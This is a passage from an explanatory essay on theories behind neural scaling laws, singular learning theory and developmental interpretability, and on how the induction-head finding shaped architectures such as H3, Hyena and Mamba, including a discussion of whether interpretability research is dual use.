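If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of learned skills n is proportional to model size N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^(−α). For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a skill once it has seen a threshold number of examples that need it. With D examples, the rarest skill to pass the threshold has a rank proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), so the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

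The data exponent should therefore always be smaller than the parameter exponent. The constants DeepMind published in 2022 roughly agree, since a parameter exponent of 0.34 predicts a data exponent of 0.25 and the published value was 0.28. But the data exponent is the larger of the two in both Kaplan's results (0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data) and the corrected Chinchilla results (0.348 and 0.366).

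### Testing the skills model

Michaud and colleagues first built a task that satisfied their assumptions. Each input had 500 switches, one of them on, followed by 100 random bits. The active switch selected three of the random bits, and the network had to predict whether their sum was odd or even. This gave 500 subtasks, with the kth most common appearing at a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.4. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units on up to 5 million examples. The average loss fell smoothly, at roughly the predicted rates, while the loss on any one subtask stayed level and then dropped suddenly. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) later worked out the mathematics of a simpler version of this task.

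The experiment shows that many sudden improvements can add up to a smooth power law. It can't show that language works this way, because the researchers built the power law into the frequencies.

For language, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text, and recorded the loss on about 10 million individual tokens. Average loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 across the first six models, but the seventh and largest broke the trend, so they left it out. If each token depended on one skill, its loss would drop at one model size and stay flat elsewhere. Some tokens did this, but most improved at several sizes, and the losses did not separate into a solved group and an unsolved one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens draw on many skills at once, but concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as gradual.

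They then tried to find the skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model already predicted well, computed the gradient for each one, and grouped tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions. Many of the groups made sense, such as one of tokens that continued a numbered sequence. If the theory holds, group size should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08, which is steeper by one than the exponent for the loss. They measured −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2.

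The measured slope of −1.24 is too imprecise to test the theory well. It corresponds to a loss exponent of 0.24, three times the measured loss exponent, and the margin of error allows anything from about 0.04 to 0.44. The theory also concerns loss above the floor, for which the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 is arguably the better comparison. That exponent implies a slope of −1.35, which is also within the margin of error.

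Later work supports parts of this model. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites one study that split language models' loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average loss doesn't show, and another in which models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. The second finding fits poorly with the original model, in which skills are independent and only frequency determines the order in which they are learned. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) makes the same objection, and adds that researchers can identify quanta only after training and that the quanta they identify often don't correspond to skills people can interpret.

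*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, by Ari Brill, combines the skills account and the data-dimension account in a single model of the data.

### Features that share dimensions

An explanation that depends less on the data came from interpretability research. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic, including Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, published a small model of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. A layer of width m has only m directions at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with others. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used a version of that model to study how loss changes with width.

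Their network receives a list of features, most of them zero, compresses the list into m numbers, and is trained to reconstruct the original. Each feature has its own direction in the compressed space. When only feature j is active, the reconstruction of another feature i has an error equal to the overlap between their two directions, and the loss is the square of that error.

The typical size of a squared overlap follows from geometry. Choose axes so that direction j is the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of direction i. The squares of all m coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so if the directions are spread evenly, each square averages 1/m:

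loss from overlap ∝ 1 ÷ m

Arranging the directions carefully barely improves on this. With 50,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by about 0.015 or more, and 0.015 squared is roughly 1/4,096.

Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay, which normally pulls weights towards zero. With positive decay, the network stored roughly the m most frequent features and ignored the rest. Its loss was the combined frequency of the ignored features, as in the skills model, and followed a power law only when the frequencies did. With negative decay, which pushes every direction towards a length of 1, the network stored all the features with some overlap. The loss then fell roughly as 1/m for several quite different frequency patterns.

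Liu and colleagues then turned to real models, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examining the output matrix, which holds one direction per token. In four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. They also fitted the models' losses as a power of width plus a part that does not depend on model size, and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. A less direct estimate from DeepMind's Chinchilla runs gave 0.88 ± 0.06. Token frequencies fall approximately as one over rank, and at that rate a network that kept only the most frequent features would improve very slowly with width. Liu and colleagues therefore think that language models are in strong superposition.

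### Depth and training time

The 2025 study covered only width. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Yizhou Liu combines it with two papers from 2026 and models the loss as a floor plus three power laws. Liu fits this sum to about 200 of the Chinchilla runs that Epoch AI recovered.

| What is limited | Proposed cause of the error | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Width | Features overlap | 1 | 0.98 ± 0.08 |
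| Depth | Similar layers average out each other's errors | 1 | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
| Training text | Gradients shrink as the model becomes confident | 1/3 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The last cause is softmax, the operation that turns a model's scores into probabilities. When one token is almost certain to come next, the model has to keep raising that token's score, and each increase makes the next gradient smaller.

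Together the three laws nearly reproduce Chinchilla's. The number of parameters, N, is about 12 × m² × depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as m³. A loss that falls as 1/m then falls as N^(−1/3), close to the N^(−0.34) that DeepMind published. The formula also suggests why Kaplan's group found that a network's shape hardly matters. The best ratio of width to depth is about 70, but any ratio from 30 to 180 raises the removable loss by less than 5%. The text exponent, 0.30, is close to 1/3 but about three standard errors below it. Liu's explanation is that training time is only roughly proportional to the amount of text.

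*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which Liu also co-wrote, extended the superposition explanation to training time. A small network learned to copy a fixed network that processed 1,024 features. Without superposition, it learned each feature at a speed proportional to that feature's frequency. If frequencies fall as 1/k^a, the network learns the first t^(1/a) features by time t, and the loss from the rest falls as t^(−(1−1/a)). The skills model has the same rule for training steps, written in different symbols. For a = 1.1, the exponent is only 0.09.

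When the researchers compressed the features into a narrower layer, the exponent rose to about 1 in the middle of training, whatever the feature frequencies. Random compression mixes rare features with common ones, so the network learned them all in parallel. The advantage was temporary, because the narrow network could never exactly match the network it was learning to copy. Chen and colleagues can't explain why the exponent settles at 1.

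An exponent of 1 also doesn't match real language models. It would mean that ten times as much training removes 90% of the loss caused by stopping early, but with the fitted exponent of 0.30 it removes only half. The network studied had no softmax, and its compression was random and fixed, whereas a language model learns its own. The result is better evidence that superposition can change the order of learning than that it sets the speed of pre-training.

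### What a matching exponent can prove

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review published in September, raises two objections to the claim about width. One is that the 1/m law still depends on how often features occur. If frequencies fall steeply, as 1/k^α with α above 1.5, the exponent in the toy model becomes about 2(α − 1), so frequencies of 1/k² would give an exponent of 2. Liu and colleagues had already reported this pattern in their experiments but could not derive it. Token frequencies are well within the range where 1/m holds, but tokens are only a stand-in for whatever features a language model uses, and nobody knows how often those occur.

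The other objection is that the measurements concern a single matrix, so they support a particular interpretation of the output layer but don't identify what makes the loss fall in the rest of the network. The toy model has no Transformer layers. Liu and colleagues accept that processing in those layers must also add to the loss, and expect that part to fall at a similar rate. In the open model families they measured, larger models were also deeper, so a fit to width alone can't separate the effects of width and depth. The later fit does separate them, but its depth exponent is very uncertain.

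The exponent is weak evidence for superposition, because averaging out noise also gives 1/m. The measured overlaps are more specific to superposition. Shi and colleagues suggest a stronger test: change the width or the feature frequencies and see whether the measured interference predicts the change in loss.

### Advice and use

Michaud and colleagues offered little advice on training. They hoped that a complete list of a network's skills would amount to an understanding of it, and that forecasters could estimate when a model will acquire a skill from how often the training text requires it. Advice on choosing data came from a parallel line of work that included Skill-It, a method published the same year that uses dependencies between skills to choose training text. Michaud and colleagues cite Skill-It as related work, so it did not grow out of their model.

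The skills model has had one clear practical use, in a formula for training on limited text. The Chinchilla formula adds the penalties for model size and text, so it implies that extra text lowers the loss equally for small and large models. Xu and colleagues found that it helped large models more. Starting from the skills model, they wrote a law in which size and text jointly limit the number of skills learned:

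loss = E + (A ÷ N^ρ + B ÷ U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Here U is the number of unique tokens and ρ sets how sharp the transition is between the two limits. When ρ = 1, the formula is the plain skills law. They fitted several formulas to 20 models, then to only the 15 trained on the least text, to predict the other five. Finally, they fitted the formulas to another group's data. The table gives the typical error in the loss.

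| Formula | Fitted constants | All 20 models | Prediction for the most text | Another group's data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff's effective tokens | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Plain skills law | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Xu's version | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The plain skills law does better than the Chinchilla formula with one fewer constant, which supports the theory better than the clustering experiment does. Meta's *Skaling* formula has a similar shape, although it came from fitting rather than from a theory of skills. But the fitted floor in Xu's version is only 0.31, against about 1.8 in the corrected Chinchilla fit, so its constants probably don't measure real properties of language. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 400 million unique tokens, far below frontier scale.

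*Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a report on an open hybrid language model, connects the skills model most closely to a real training project. It cites a later essay by Michaud and relates scaling to the tasks a network design can express. Such an analysis can help explain why one design scales better than another, but it doesn't show developers how to set up a run.

Liu and colleagues argued that adding width is an inefficient way to lower the loss, and that encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones. Their example was nGPT, an existing design that keeps internal signals and rows of weights at a fixed length, much as negative weight decay does in their toy model. They also expected ordinary weight decay to suppress superposition, but the published Muon recipes still use it. Xu and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on the same text needed much more weight decay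 than usual. With stronger decay and other settings tuned to match, the loss of a 257-million-parameter model fell from 3.88 to 3.42. That may only reflect the need to prevent memorization, which matters less with fresh text.

Liu later advised changing the architecture so that layers do different jobs and the model narrows down the likely tokens before choosing one. According to this theory, halving the loss above the floor currently takes 64 times the compute, and the most optimistic forecast is that this could fall to four times. Liu also recommended training for more steps on good data instead of continually adding new text, but Chai and Xiong's measurements of how quickly repeated tokens lose value suggest a limit to how much this can help.

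No developer is publicly known to have chosen a setting for a large training run because of any of these explanations, though closed developers might have done so without saying. The advice drawn from them is also hard to apply. μP specified exactly how to change each layer's learning rate, and others could check the result on small models. The advice to encourage superposition comes with no such rule, and nobody has yet shown how much compute it would save in a language model compared with a well-tuned baseline.

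If someone did, the benefit would come with a loss of interpretability, because overlapping features are a large part of what makes networks hard to understand. Chen and colleagues present their work as a step towards better interpretability tools, but acknowledge in the same statement that "improvements in training efficiency naturally accelerate the general capabilities of AI systems".

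## 2022 to 2026: developmental interpretability and singular learning theory

In Michaud and colleagues' skills model, a network gains abilities one at a time while its average loss falls smoothly, so a developer who watches only the loss misses most of the changes inside the network. Researchers in developmental interpretability try to detect these changes by studying how a network's internal structure forms during training. Their main tool is singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed over about twenty years.

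Much of its application to language models comes from Daniel Murfet and Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation. According to his MATS profile, *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, Murfet was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne until early 2025, when he left to direct research at Timaeus. Timaeus says it aims to understand how training data gives rise to a model's behaviour. The motive is safety, but anyone who understood this would also know a lot about choosing training data.

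### How much room a solution leaves

A neural network's parameters can change without changing its predictions, which violates a usual assumption of textbook statistics. In many designs, for example, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. Every network of that design has this freedom, so we learn little about a particular network from it. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), Murfet says it matters more that different solutions leave different kinds of freedom.

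The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures how much room there is around a solution. Take a trained network and consider all the nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, so does the volume of that region. Apart from a slowly changing factor,

volume ∝ ε^λ

Suppose the loss rises as the square of the distance in D directions and stays flat in the rest. To keep the loss within ε, the weights can move only about √ε in each of the D directions. The volume is then proportional to ε^(D/2), so λ = D/2. In Murfet's example of a model with ten parameters, λ is 5 if the loss constrains all ten and 4 if it constrains only eight. Halving ε shrinks the region 32-fold in the first case and 16-fold in the second. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance adds only a quarter to λ. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that few of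 its weights need precise values.

### Why more data can favour a more complex solution

A Bayesian learner starts by treating many weight settings as possible and, as data arrive, shifts probability towards the ones that predict the data best. Watanabe worked out how much probability collects around each solution. The result is usually written as a free energy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, up to a constant that is the same for every solution:

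free energy ≈ n × L + λ × log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss on them, and log is the natural logarithm. A solution whose free energy is lower than another's by 5 is about 150 times as probable. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity.

In a made-up case, a simple solution has a loss of 2.1 and λ = 50, and a more exact one has a loss of 2.0 and λ = 200. With 1,000 examples, the more exact solution's first term is 100 lower, but its second term is 1,036 higher.

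| Training examples | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, exact solution | More probable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2,445 | 3,382 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 21,461 | 21,842 | Simple |
| 20,000 | 42,495 | 41,981 | Exact |
| 100,000 | 210,576 | 202,303 | Exact |

The two solutions are equally probable at about 14,400 examples. By this formula, the odds in favour of the exact solution are about 8,000 to 1 after only 100 more examples, so the learner switches abruptly. Over a long run it might make several such switches, each to a more complex solution with a lower loss.

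Developers train networks with gradient descent, which follows a single path through the weights instead of comparing all the alternatives, as Bayesian learning does. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether singular learning theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. The best evidence for a link comes from very small networks, in which Bayesian learning and gradient descent jumped between the same sorts of solution.

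### Five stages in a small language model

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced an estimate based on sampling. A program starts at the trained weights and takes many small steps downhill, with random noise added and a constant pull back towards the start. Then

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at the trained weights)

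where nβ sets how strongly the sampler prefers a low loss. If the loss is bowl-shaped, the noise adds about 1 ÷ (2nβ) to the average loss for each direction in which the loss rises. Multiplying by nβ gives half the number of those directions, which is the right answer for a bowl.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this estimate while training a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention. They used brief plateaus in the curve to divide training into five stages, then looked for changes in the network during each stage.

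| Training steps | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use each token's position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some first-layer attention heads came to focus on the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed in the second layer |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | No significant change found |

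Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head determines which earlier tokens to draw on. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. If "the cat" has already appeared in the text, the head helps the model predict "cat" after the next "the". Induction heads rely on the previous-token heads in the first layer, so the third and fourth stages produced parts of the same mechanism.

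Hoogland and colleagues call their finding preliminary, and their method has an obvious weakness. They fixed the boundaries first and then searched for changes to match, so they were likely to find some. However, similar stages appeared when they repeated the training from other random starting points. They also trained a 50,000-parameter network on the simpler task of fitting straight-line relationships to examples in its input. In that network, λ showed clear boundaries that standard measures of curvature did not. In its later stages, the network kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on unusually large ones, which its ordinary loss would not have shown.

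The estimate of λ also fell during some stages, including the language model's third, although in the usual picture each switch should raise λ. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation an open problem.

Later work estimated λ for individual attention heads. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports that heads in both layers first memorised simple groups of tokens. Around the end of the third stage, the first-layer heads began to forget some of these groups and support the second-layer heads, which moved on to harder patterns such as nested brackets.

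### Larger models and compression

A network should tolerate less precise weights if many nearby weight settings perform about as well. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved a version of this idea. Under idealised assumptions, a model can be used to encode a dataset with a code only about λ × log n longer than the shortest possible one. They then compressed models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points in training, using quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and other methods. Models with a higher estimated λ tolerated less compression, and for quantization the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

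Nobody knows the true λ of a large Transformer, so this agreement is a useful check on the estimates. Its practical value is less clear, because a developer can find out how far a model can be compressed by compressing it and measuring the loss, as Urdshals and colleagues did. The coefficient would help if it showed that a better compression method was still possible, and Urdshals and colleagues hope it will eventually set limits on compression.

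An independent test from the University of California, Los Angeles, was less encouraging. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B matches brackets. They identified the mechanism by disabling parts of the network, then measured the shape of the loss around all 144 components, including the attention heads, at 154 points in training. Changes in a component's curvature followed changes in its importance to the task with a median correlation of 0.51, but most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. Two related measures were more specific to individual components.

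Ji and colleagues also found a fault in the usual sampling method. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size, enough to change the model's predictions. When the pull back toward the starting weights was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull. Earlier estimates for large models may therefore describe a wider region than the theory intends, although their match with compression suggests that they still measure something real.

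### Choosing training data

The most direct route from this research to better training is through data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, begin with a quantity called a susceptibility, which measures how the room around one part of a network responds when a particular token gets slightly more weight in training. They estimate it from the same noisy sampling, by recording how the loss on that token varies with the overall loss as that part's weights move. The results form a table, χ, with a row for each part of the network and a column for each token. For small changes,

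change in internal structure = χ × change in data

Given a desired change in structure, one can invert this equation to find the smallest change in data that should produce it.

They tested the idea on the induction heads of the same 3-million-parameter model. They found the tokens most closely tied to these heads, gave them 0, 1, 2 or 4 times the normal weight, and trained four models with each setting. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost never formed. With a weight of four they formed earlier, and models often had three of them instead of one or two.

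In a second experiment, networks learned to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training set left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, so a network could score perfectly by either checking the nesting or just counting. Accuracy on the omitted strings shows which rule a network learned. It averaged 31% with the original data. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that should make one rule more complex than the other. Adding strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets made all 100 retrained networks count, and accuracy fell to 0.4%. Adding strings whose counts differed by two raised accuracy to 50%.

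The second kind of string worked for an unexpected reason. Wang and Murfet had chosen it to raise λ for networks that count, but it lowered λ for both kinds of network, and most for those that check the nesting. The measurements helped them pick useful examples, but the explanation was wrong in one of the two cases, perhaps because the equation holds only for very small changes in the data.

Neither experiment showed a gain in training efficiency. On ordinary text, the model trained with unchanged data weights had the lowest loss, and even the models that formed induction heads sooner did worse. Keeping the extra weight for the whole run probably hurt, because those models were training on an unrepresentative mix of data. Wang and Murfet hope to adjust the data during training instead, and think a brief adjustment at the right moment might be enough. This could help with ordering training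 data as well as selecting it, but they have not yet tested it.

The method also takes a lot of compute. If a backward pass counts as three forward passes, training the small model took the equivalent of about 15 million forward passes, and measuring enough tokens for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion, or about 500 times as many. Wang and Murfet argue that measurement will take relatively less compute for larger models, because the compute for compute-optimal training grows with the square of model size, while the compute for measuring a fixed sample of text grows only in proportion to size. But a developer who wants to weight every training token has to measure every token, and the amount of training text also grows with model size. Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict the measurements.

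Researchers have since studied models closer to those in commercial use. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the approach to biases in reward models, which score answers during post-training. Ji and colleagues mention a 9-billion-parameter reward model among the systems studied with these methods.

### Early warning

An estimate of λ could also show a developer that a network is about to change. Murfet has written that training and test performance lag behind such transitions, and that λ changed earlier in a small model of superposition. Murfet did not know whether this was early enough to catch a new structure as it started to form. With enough notice, a developer could save extra copies of the model, test it for new abilities, or change the data or learning rate.

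Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads of the induction mechanism began to work together in the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed it. They detected this with a measure designed for induction heads, so it doesn't prove that λ would give an early warning. Ji's results suggest that at a billion parameters such a signal would mostly show that the whole model was changing, not which ability was forming. Murfet told Filan in 2024 that it was still unclear whether distinct phases matter in very large models. If the transitions that matter for safety are small, finding them may take a lot of compute.

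### What the researchers say about dual use

Murfet's clearest statement about dual use is a comment on the April 2023 LessWrong post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Murfet argued for aggressively recruiting academics into alignment and interpretability, since they would publish something anyway and many already did capabilities work. Murfet expected them to join because the work was interesting or high in status, and thought they "would gravitate towards the kinds of work that are dual-use", but still considered this an improvement. Murfet also acknowledged that successful recruitment would weaken the safety community's influence over norms such as when to publish.

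The post recommends showing work with high capability potential to a few trusted people first. It reports that two capabilities papers cited Anthropic's research on induction heads as a core motivation, and that their authors confirmed this, but says interpretability had so far led to very few capability gains. One commenter thought this was only because interpretability research was still poor. In this view, understanding a network helps people improve it about as much as align it, so any tool good enough for safety would also advance capabilities.

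A year later Murfet gave Filan a more conditional answer. If AI progress stalled for lack of some deep insight, a theory of how data shapes a network's structure could help someone design a better architecture, and the group would have to reconsider its work. If progress continued without such an insight, the added harm would be small. Murfet believed that progress in capabilities had needed almost no theory up to then, but that alignment might be impossible without it.

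Progress has not stalled since 2024, so by this test the research still looks fairly safe. But the test concerns new architectures, and patterning could also increase capabilities, since selecting data to produce a chosen internal structure can promote useful abilities as well as safe ones. Wang and Murfet propose using patterning against unwanted behaviour, such as reward models' preference for long answers, by making the simple but wrong rule more complex for the network to learn. Murfet said in 2024 that the group favoured directions that seemed to help alignment more than capabilities, but had no systematic way to weigh the two.

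## What the case predicts for interpretability

Research on how networks behave has become training practice once, so interpretability findings could too. How likely that is depends on how similar the two kinds of research are. Scaling laws and μP had four properties that made them easy to adopt, and interpretability findings so far have had few of them.

### Why developers could use scaling laws and μP

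Each result gave developers a number or a rule for an expensive decision. OpenAI could get a rough model size from Kaplan's formulas, and μP gives a learning rate for every layer.

The results also concerned pre-training loss, which developers were already trying to lower, so nobody had to argue that the improvement mattered. Developers could check the results on small models, using little compute. Engineers could apply them without knowing why they held. OpenAI used Kaplan's exponents even though nobody could explain them in 2020.

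Being correct mattered less. Kaplan's rule for dividing a compute budget was wrong, and developers of the largest models followed it for two years.

The table compares interpretability with these results. It separates findings about trained models, such as the mechanism behind an ability, from findings about training, such as when that mechanism forms.

| Property | Scaling laws and μP | Findings about trained models | Findings about training |
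| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number or rule for an expensive decision | Model size, amount of text, learning rates | No. A mechanism may suggest a new design, but someone has to invent it | Partly. Wang and Murfet's patterning method gives each token a weight in the training data |
| About pre-training loss | Yes | Rarely. Most explain a single behaviour | Partly. The formation of some mechanisms is visible in the loss, but reweighting data to speed it up raised the loss |
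| Cheap to check on small models | Yes | Yes for the mechanism, no for its importance in large models | Not yet. Measuring one small model took about 500 times as much compute as training it |
| Usable without a further insight | Mostly, though μP needed separate rules for Adam | No | Not yet. Nobody knows how much to change the data, or when |

Findings about training are closer to being usable, so if the analogy holds, it should hold for them first. But the best-documented case so far began with a mechanism, the induction head, and researchers had to design new networks to use it.

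### Induction heads

Hoogland and colleagues watched induction heads form. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. It relies on previous-token heads, which copy information about each token into the next position. The induction head then looks for a position where that information matches the current token. Because this rule works for any tokens, the model can use it on sequences it never saw in training.

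Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggested in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They measured it by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. They followed 34 Transformers through training and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when most of the in-context learning also appeared and the loss curve showed a bump. When they altered the network so that the bump came at a different time, the induction heads and in-context learning shifted with it. Disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small models, but for large models they had only correlations.

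*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) later found the same match on a much simpler task. A small Transformer first learned to guess between the two labels in its input. Its loss then fell suddenly to nearly zero as the induction heads formed.

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic gave safety as their motive. They hoped that reverse engineering models would help with safety problems, and they worried that dangerous abilities might also form abruptly. Four of them, Amodei, Brown, Kaplan and McCandlish, had helped to produce both the scaling laws and the interpretability finding that designers of new architectures soon took up.

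### H3

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its compute grows with the square of the text's length. State-space layers avoid this by keeping a running state:

new state = A × old state + B × current input

output = C × new state + D × current input

Language models built from state space layers had higher losses than Transformers. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason by training two-layer models on two small tasks. In the first, taken from research on induction heads, the model must recall the token that came after a special marker. In the second, associative recall, the model sees a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by a key such as "a", and must supply the matching value, 2.

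| Type of layer | Induction task | Associative recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% |
| S4D, a state-space layer | 36% | 86% |
| Gated State Spaces, a state-space layer designed for language | 7% | 78% |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

*H3* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2023) reported that S4D scored 20%, Gated State Spaces 27% and H3 99% on a harder version of associative recall with longer strings and more symbols.

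They concluded that existing state-space layers could not do two things: remember a token that followed a particular event, and compare tokens across the text. They designed H3 to do both. Like attention, it computes a query, a key and a value from each token. It combines them as

output = query × long memory(short memory(key) × value)

where both memories are state-space layers. The short memory holds the last few tokens, and the long memory can keep something until the end of the text. The next table follows one simplified channel, which handles only the key "a".

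| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was the previous token "a"? (short memory) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value in the long memory | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Is the current token "a"? (query) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Fu and colleagues then trained 12-layer language models of about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. They published perplexities, and the table below lists the corresponding losses (the natural logarithm of perplexity).

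| Type of layer | Loss, all layers of this type | Loss with two attention layers added back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S4D | 3.21 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 3.18 | 2.99 |
| H3 | 3.04 | 2.98 |
| Attention | 3.03 | – |

The recall tasks had identified a real weakness, since H3 without attention removed most of the gap between Gated State Spaces and the Transformer. But with two attention layers in the network, Gated State Spaces came within 0.01 of H3's loss, presumably because those layers could do the recalling. Fu and colleagues used this hybrid for all their larger models, up to 2.7 billion parameters. The hybrids had lower losses than GPT-Neo, an open Transformer family, at the same sizes (1.69 against 1.74 for the largest), but most of that advantage may not depend on the part of H3 that the induction research inspired.

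### Hyena

Two months later a group that included several of the H3 researchers presented a more general design. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, described their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and made them harder, with longer texts and larger vocabularies. A Hyena layer repeats one operation as many times as its designer chooses:

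new signal = projection of the input × (long filter applied to the old signal)

A small neural network generates each filter, so a filter can cover the whole text without more parameters. H3 is the special case of Hyena with two steps and state-space filters. Hyena reached 97% accuracy on associative recall in texts of 131,000 tokens, while H3 scored under 1%.

The compute for these filters grows as L × log L for a text of L tokens. At 65,536 tokens, attention has billions of pairs to compare, while L × log₂ L is about a million. In measurements, the filters were about 100 times faster than a fast implementation of attention at that length and twice as fast at 8,192 tokens. As texts got shorter, the advantage disappeared somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, because chips run attention more efficiently than the filters.

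Poli and colleagues' main claim for language was that Hyena matched Transformers with 20% less compute. They compared two models of 355 million parameters, each trained on 15 billion tokens. Hyena used 3.93 × 10¹⁹ operations and the Transformer 4.77 × 10¹⁹, a saving of 18%, but Hyena's perplexity was 9.2 and the Transformer's 9.1. By Kaplan's law for compute, a Transformer could reach 9.2 with about a tenth less compute, which leaves Hyena a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 1.1. The perplexities are rounded, so the true figure could easily be 1.2 or 1.0. The texts were also only about 2,000 tokens long, and at that length Hyena was slower than fast attention, so using fewer operations did not save time.

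More important for the analogy, Poli and colleagues found that ranking several designs by their scores on the small tasks gave the same order as ranking them by their loss on ordinary text. The finding about induction heads had given them a test that took little compute, ran on small models and predicted pre-training loss. Turning the finding into a test gave it two of the four properties, but it still didn't provide a design or settings. For those, H3's developers drew on signal processing and on linear attention, an older approximation of attention that takes less compute.

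### How the architectures fared

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, presented H3 as a real example of a mostly theoretical worry. The post expressed doubt that this type of architecture would become the state of the art, but took the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously because of it. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, replied that people had credited interpretability with capability advances before, and that none of those advances had lasted as models grew. Chan cited the "bitter lesson", that general methods with more compute tend to beat designs with structure built in by hand. The exceptions listed in the discussion were attention, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), better ways of encoding position, and layer normalization. Because so few advances last, Chan thought each new case was weak evidence, but that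 a single lasting one could matter a great deal.

Chan seems to have been right about H3 and Hyena as designs for language models, since no leading model is publicly known to use either. Their descendants did better. Gu and Dao, who had worked on both designs, noticed in *Mamba* (2023) that H3 and Hyena apply the same fixed dynamics at every position, so they struggle when the gap between a piece of information and its use varies. Mamba starts from H3's layout but computes some of its parameters from the current token, which lets it keep or discard information according to content. Gu and Dao used an induction task both to motivate this change and to test it, and Mamba solved the task on sequences of more than a million tokens. Their 3-billion-parameter language model matched Transformers twice its size.

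Nvidia has since applied this line of work at a much larger scale. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), most sequence-processing layers in that family of models use Mamba-2, a successor to Mamba, and only a few use attention. The layout resembles H3's hybrid of 2022. The largest model in the family, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token. Nvidia chose this design because attention has to store more data as a model writes, while a Mamba-2 layer's state stays the same size.

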